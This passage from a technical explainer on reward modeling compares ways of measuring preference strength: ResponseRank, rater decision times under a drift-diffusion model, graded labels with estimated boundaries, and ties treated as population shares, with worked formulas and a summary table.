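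ResponseRank puts comparisons into groups, such as all those by one rater, and sorts each group from the strongest apparent preference to the weakest. It adds a dummy item with a gap of 0 at the bottom. Training then makes the observed ranking more probable under a model that picks items from the top down, each with a probability proportional to e^gap among those that remain. For two comparisons, the probability is

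e^*s*₁/(e^*s*₁ + e^*s*₂ + 1) × e^*s*₂/(e^*s*₂ + 1),

where *s*₁ is the reward gap in the comparison with the stronger preference. Gaps of 2 and 1 give the ranking a probability of 49%, while gaps of 1 and 2 give it only 22%. With a single comparison in the group, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Groups that contain comparisons from different prompts also connect the units of those prompts, but each prompt keeps its own zero point.

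With simulated decision times as the signal, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's accuracy using 61–83% of the data. When all simulated raters worked at the same speed, it also raised the correlation between true and estimated distances from 0.50 to 0.66 with fairly clean times, and to 0.56 with noisier ones. Grouping decisions by rater was essential when speeds differed. In the noisier simulation, ranking everyone's decisions together gave an accuracy of 69.9%, below Bradley-Terry's 76.3%.

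The method also helped on MultiPref, where four people judged each pair. Using their agreement as the signal raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the RewardBench test, by 3.0 points over Bradley-Terry. But Bradley-Terry received one randomly chosen label for each pair, while the agreement signal used all four, so the gain may come mostly from repeated labels. When Kaufmann and colleagues used each rater's own statement that a preference was clear or slight, the gain was only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

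### How long a decision takes

The time a rater takes to decide is an attractive signal because software can record it without asking the rater anything. Researchers usually call it response time, but "decision time" avoids confusion with the responses being judged.

In the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each option. A larger difference in reward makes the evidence drift faster towards the better option. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a version with boundaries at ½ and −½ and a drift equal to the reward gap. The average boundary that people reach then equals the drift multiplied by the average time, so

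reward gap = average boundary reached / average decision time.

If we ignore the response times, this model gives the same logistic curve as Bradley-Terry. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) makes this point about choice models in economics. The table shows what the times add.

| Reward gap | Win rate | Average decision time, in the model's units |
|---|---|---|
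| 1 | 73.1% | 0.231 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.121 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.050 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 0.025 |

Choices hardly distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 20, but the average decision takes twice as long with the smaller gap. In theory, decision times can therefore reveal distances even when the gaps are too large for choices to do so.

Raters also spend time reading the responses. If reading adds one unit to every decision time, the formula gives 0.48 for a gap of 10 and 0.49 for a gap of 20. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) presents a training method in which small errors in the model of decision times don't bias the learned reward, but ignoring reading time could easily be a large error.

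The MultiPref data suggest that the time a rater takes is related more to the length of the text than to agreement among raters. Kaufmann and colleagues found a typical correlation of 0.47 between time and length, but only −0.08 between time and agreement. ResponseRank performed poorly with these times. The times also included grading several qualities and writing justifications, so a simpler task might give better results.

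Even perfectly recorded decision times wouldn't measure how much a difference between two responses matters. People can reject a response very quickly for an obvious spelling mistake, but a security flaw they barely notice produces slow, evenly split decisions, just as two nearly equal responses do.

Decision times can also help with yes/no labels, even without assuming a specific formula for the times. In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2020) study surveys that ask people whether they are happy or unhappy. They assume that people answer faster the further their happiness is from the threshold between the two answers. In the published version, Liu and Netzer (2023) report an online experiment that confirms this pattern.

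Under this assumption, fast "happy" answers come from people far above the threshold, and fast "unhappy" answers from people far below it. If, at every moment, group A has so far given at least as many "happy" answers as group B and no more "unhappy" ones, then A's happiness has first-order stochastic dominance over B's. We can therefore use decision times to answer Bond and Lang's objection. Liu and Netzer also give a weaker condition for ranking only the groups' averages, under which fast "happy" answers can make up for fast "unhappy" ones.

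The times still don't fully determine the shape of the scale. If the threshold is 0, a person at −1 and a person at 1 should take equally long. Exponentiating moves the threshold to 1 and the two people to 0.37 and 2.72, which are different distances from it. Equal times would therefore rule out the exponentiated scale. But cubing every value stretches both sides equally, so −2 and 2 become −8 and 8. Since we don't know how quickly time falls with distance, the data can't rule out the cubed scale.

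Liu and Netzer tested the method in a survey of about 4,000 Americans. They corrected for each person's general speed using how long that person took to answer a question about marital status. When questions had two possible answers, the response times ranked the groups' overall happiness in four of six comparisons, such as between people with and without children at home, but ranked no groups on political attitudes. Some of the rankings weren't statistically significant, so a larger sample might not confirm them.

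With three answers, the method failed in every comparison. The middle answer has a threshold on each side, so how quickly someone chooses it doesn't show which threshold they are closer to. For this purpose, a timed yes/no question can be more useful than a question with a third option.

### Graded labels and ties

Raters can also say how much better one response is than another. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), three to five people usually compared each pair and chose a grade from "slightly better" to "much better". They often disagreed, scoring 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. *HelpSteer2-Preference* raised this to 0.878 by keeping the three most similar grades for each pair and dropping pairs with wide disagreement or an average near zero. This filtering also removed many near-ties.

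The grades had a correlation of 0.90 with differences between the 1–5 ratings that people gave the same responses. But people gave the grades and ratings in the same session, so they may just have kept their answers consistent.

Developers have often turned grades into distances by hand. One method, tried for Llama 2, asks for a larger reward gap when the grade is stronger, with margins such as 3, 2, 1 and 0. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead estimate the boundaries between grades from the labels. The probability that a response gets at least grade *k* is

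1/(1 + e^(*ζ*ₖ − *s*)),

where *s* is the reward gap and *ζ*ₖ is the boundary for that grade. If the boundaries for "better" and "much better" are 1.5 and 3, a response with a lead of 2 gets at least "better" 62% of the time and "much better" 27% of the time.

Grades give a rough order of gaps, even between prompts, so they contain some of the information that ResponseRank uses, but they don't supply a unit. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training label falls between the right boundaries, no finite scale fits best, just as when a reward head fits choices perfectly. The penalty they add on large boundaries therefore helps set the unit.

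On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, their best model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. When they trained reward models with the hand-set methods and fitted boundaries afterwards, the best results were 16.1% for the exact grade and 48.7% for within one grade. On the usual benchmarks, which test only order, their model had the highest average score in seven of twelve combinations of training data, base model and benchmark.

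The estimated boundaries can correct for habits that raters share. When the team shifted every label by one grade, accuracy hardly changed. But a single set of boundaries can't correct for differences between a rater who says "much better" readily and one who rarely does. These differences don't cancel the way a rater's severity does when they only choose between two responses.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, instead relate grades to the share of the population that prefers the first response. They code a win as 1, "slightly better" as 0.75, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and assume that the average label for a pair equals that share. They suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response.

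Under this assumption, ties and grades reduce noise but add no information beyond what unlimited choices would provide. If 80% of people prefer a response, binary labels have a variance of 0.16. Labels that are wins 60% of the time and ties 40% of the time have the same average, counting a tie as half a win, but a variance of 0.06. One such label therefore reduces noise as much as about 2.7 binary labels. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that both kinds of label have the same expected loss, so with unlimited data they lead to the same rewards.

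Nearly everyone prefers the text with the spelling slip corrected, so a rater who follows these instructions should give it a full "better". A rater grading the size of the improvement should say "slightly better", and only this second answer contains information about importance that choices lack.

### What each addition fixes

The table compares these additions with repeated labels and with the two fixed thresholds that determine both a response's mean quality and its spread.

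| Extra information | What it settles | What it leaves open | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated labels | win rates or yes rates for individual pairs or responses | zero point, unit and shape | none for the rates; distances need a known response curve |
| Two fixed thresholds | zero point, unit and spread, across prompts | shape | normal noise and the same thresholds for every prompt |
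| Payments | shape and a common unit across prompts | each prompt's zero point | honest answers, constant value of money, comparable raters |
| Ranked gaps (ResponseRank) | shape, and relative units of prompts ranked together | each prompt's zero point and the overall unit | the signal follows preference strength within each group |
| Decision times for choices | distances between responses when one nearly always wins | each prompt's zero point | drift-diffusion, with reading time removed |
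| Decision times for yes/no labels | the order of some averages, and the balance between the two sides of the threshold | stretches that affect both sides equally | answers get faster with distance, equally on both sides |
| Grades for the size of a difference | a rough order of gaps, across prompts | each prompt's zero point, the unit and the finer shape | grades mean the same for every prompt and rater |
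| Ties and grades as population shares | nothing new, but less noise | everything that choices leave open | the average label equals the share who prefer the response |
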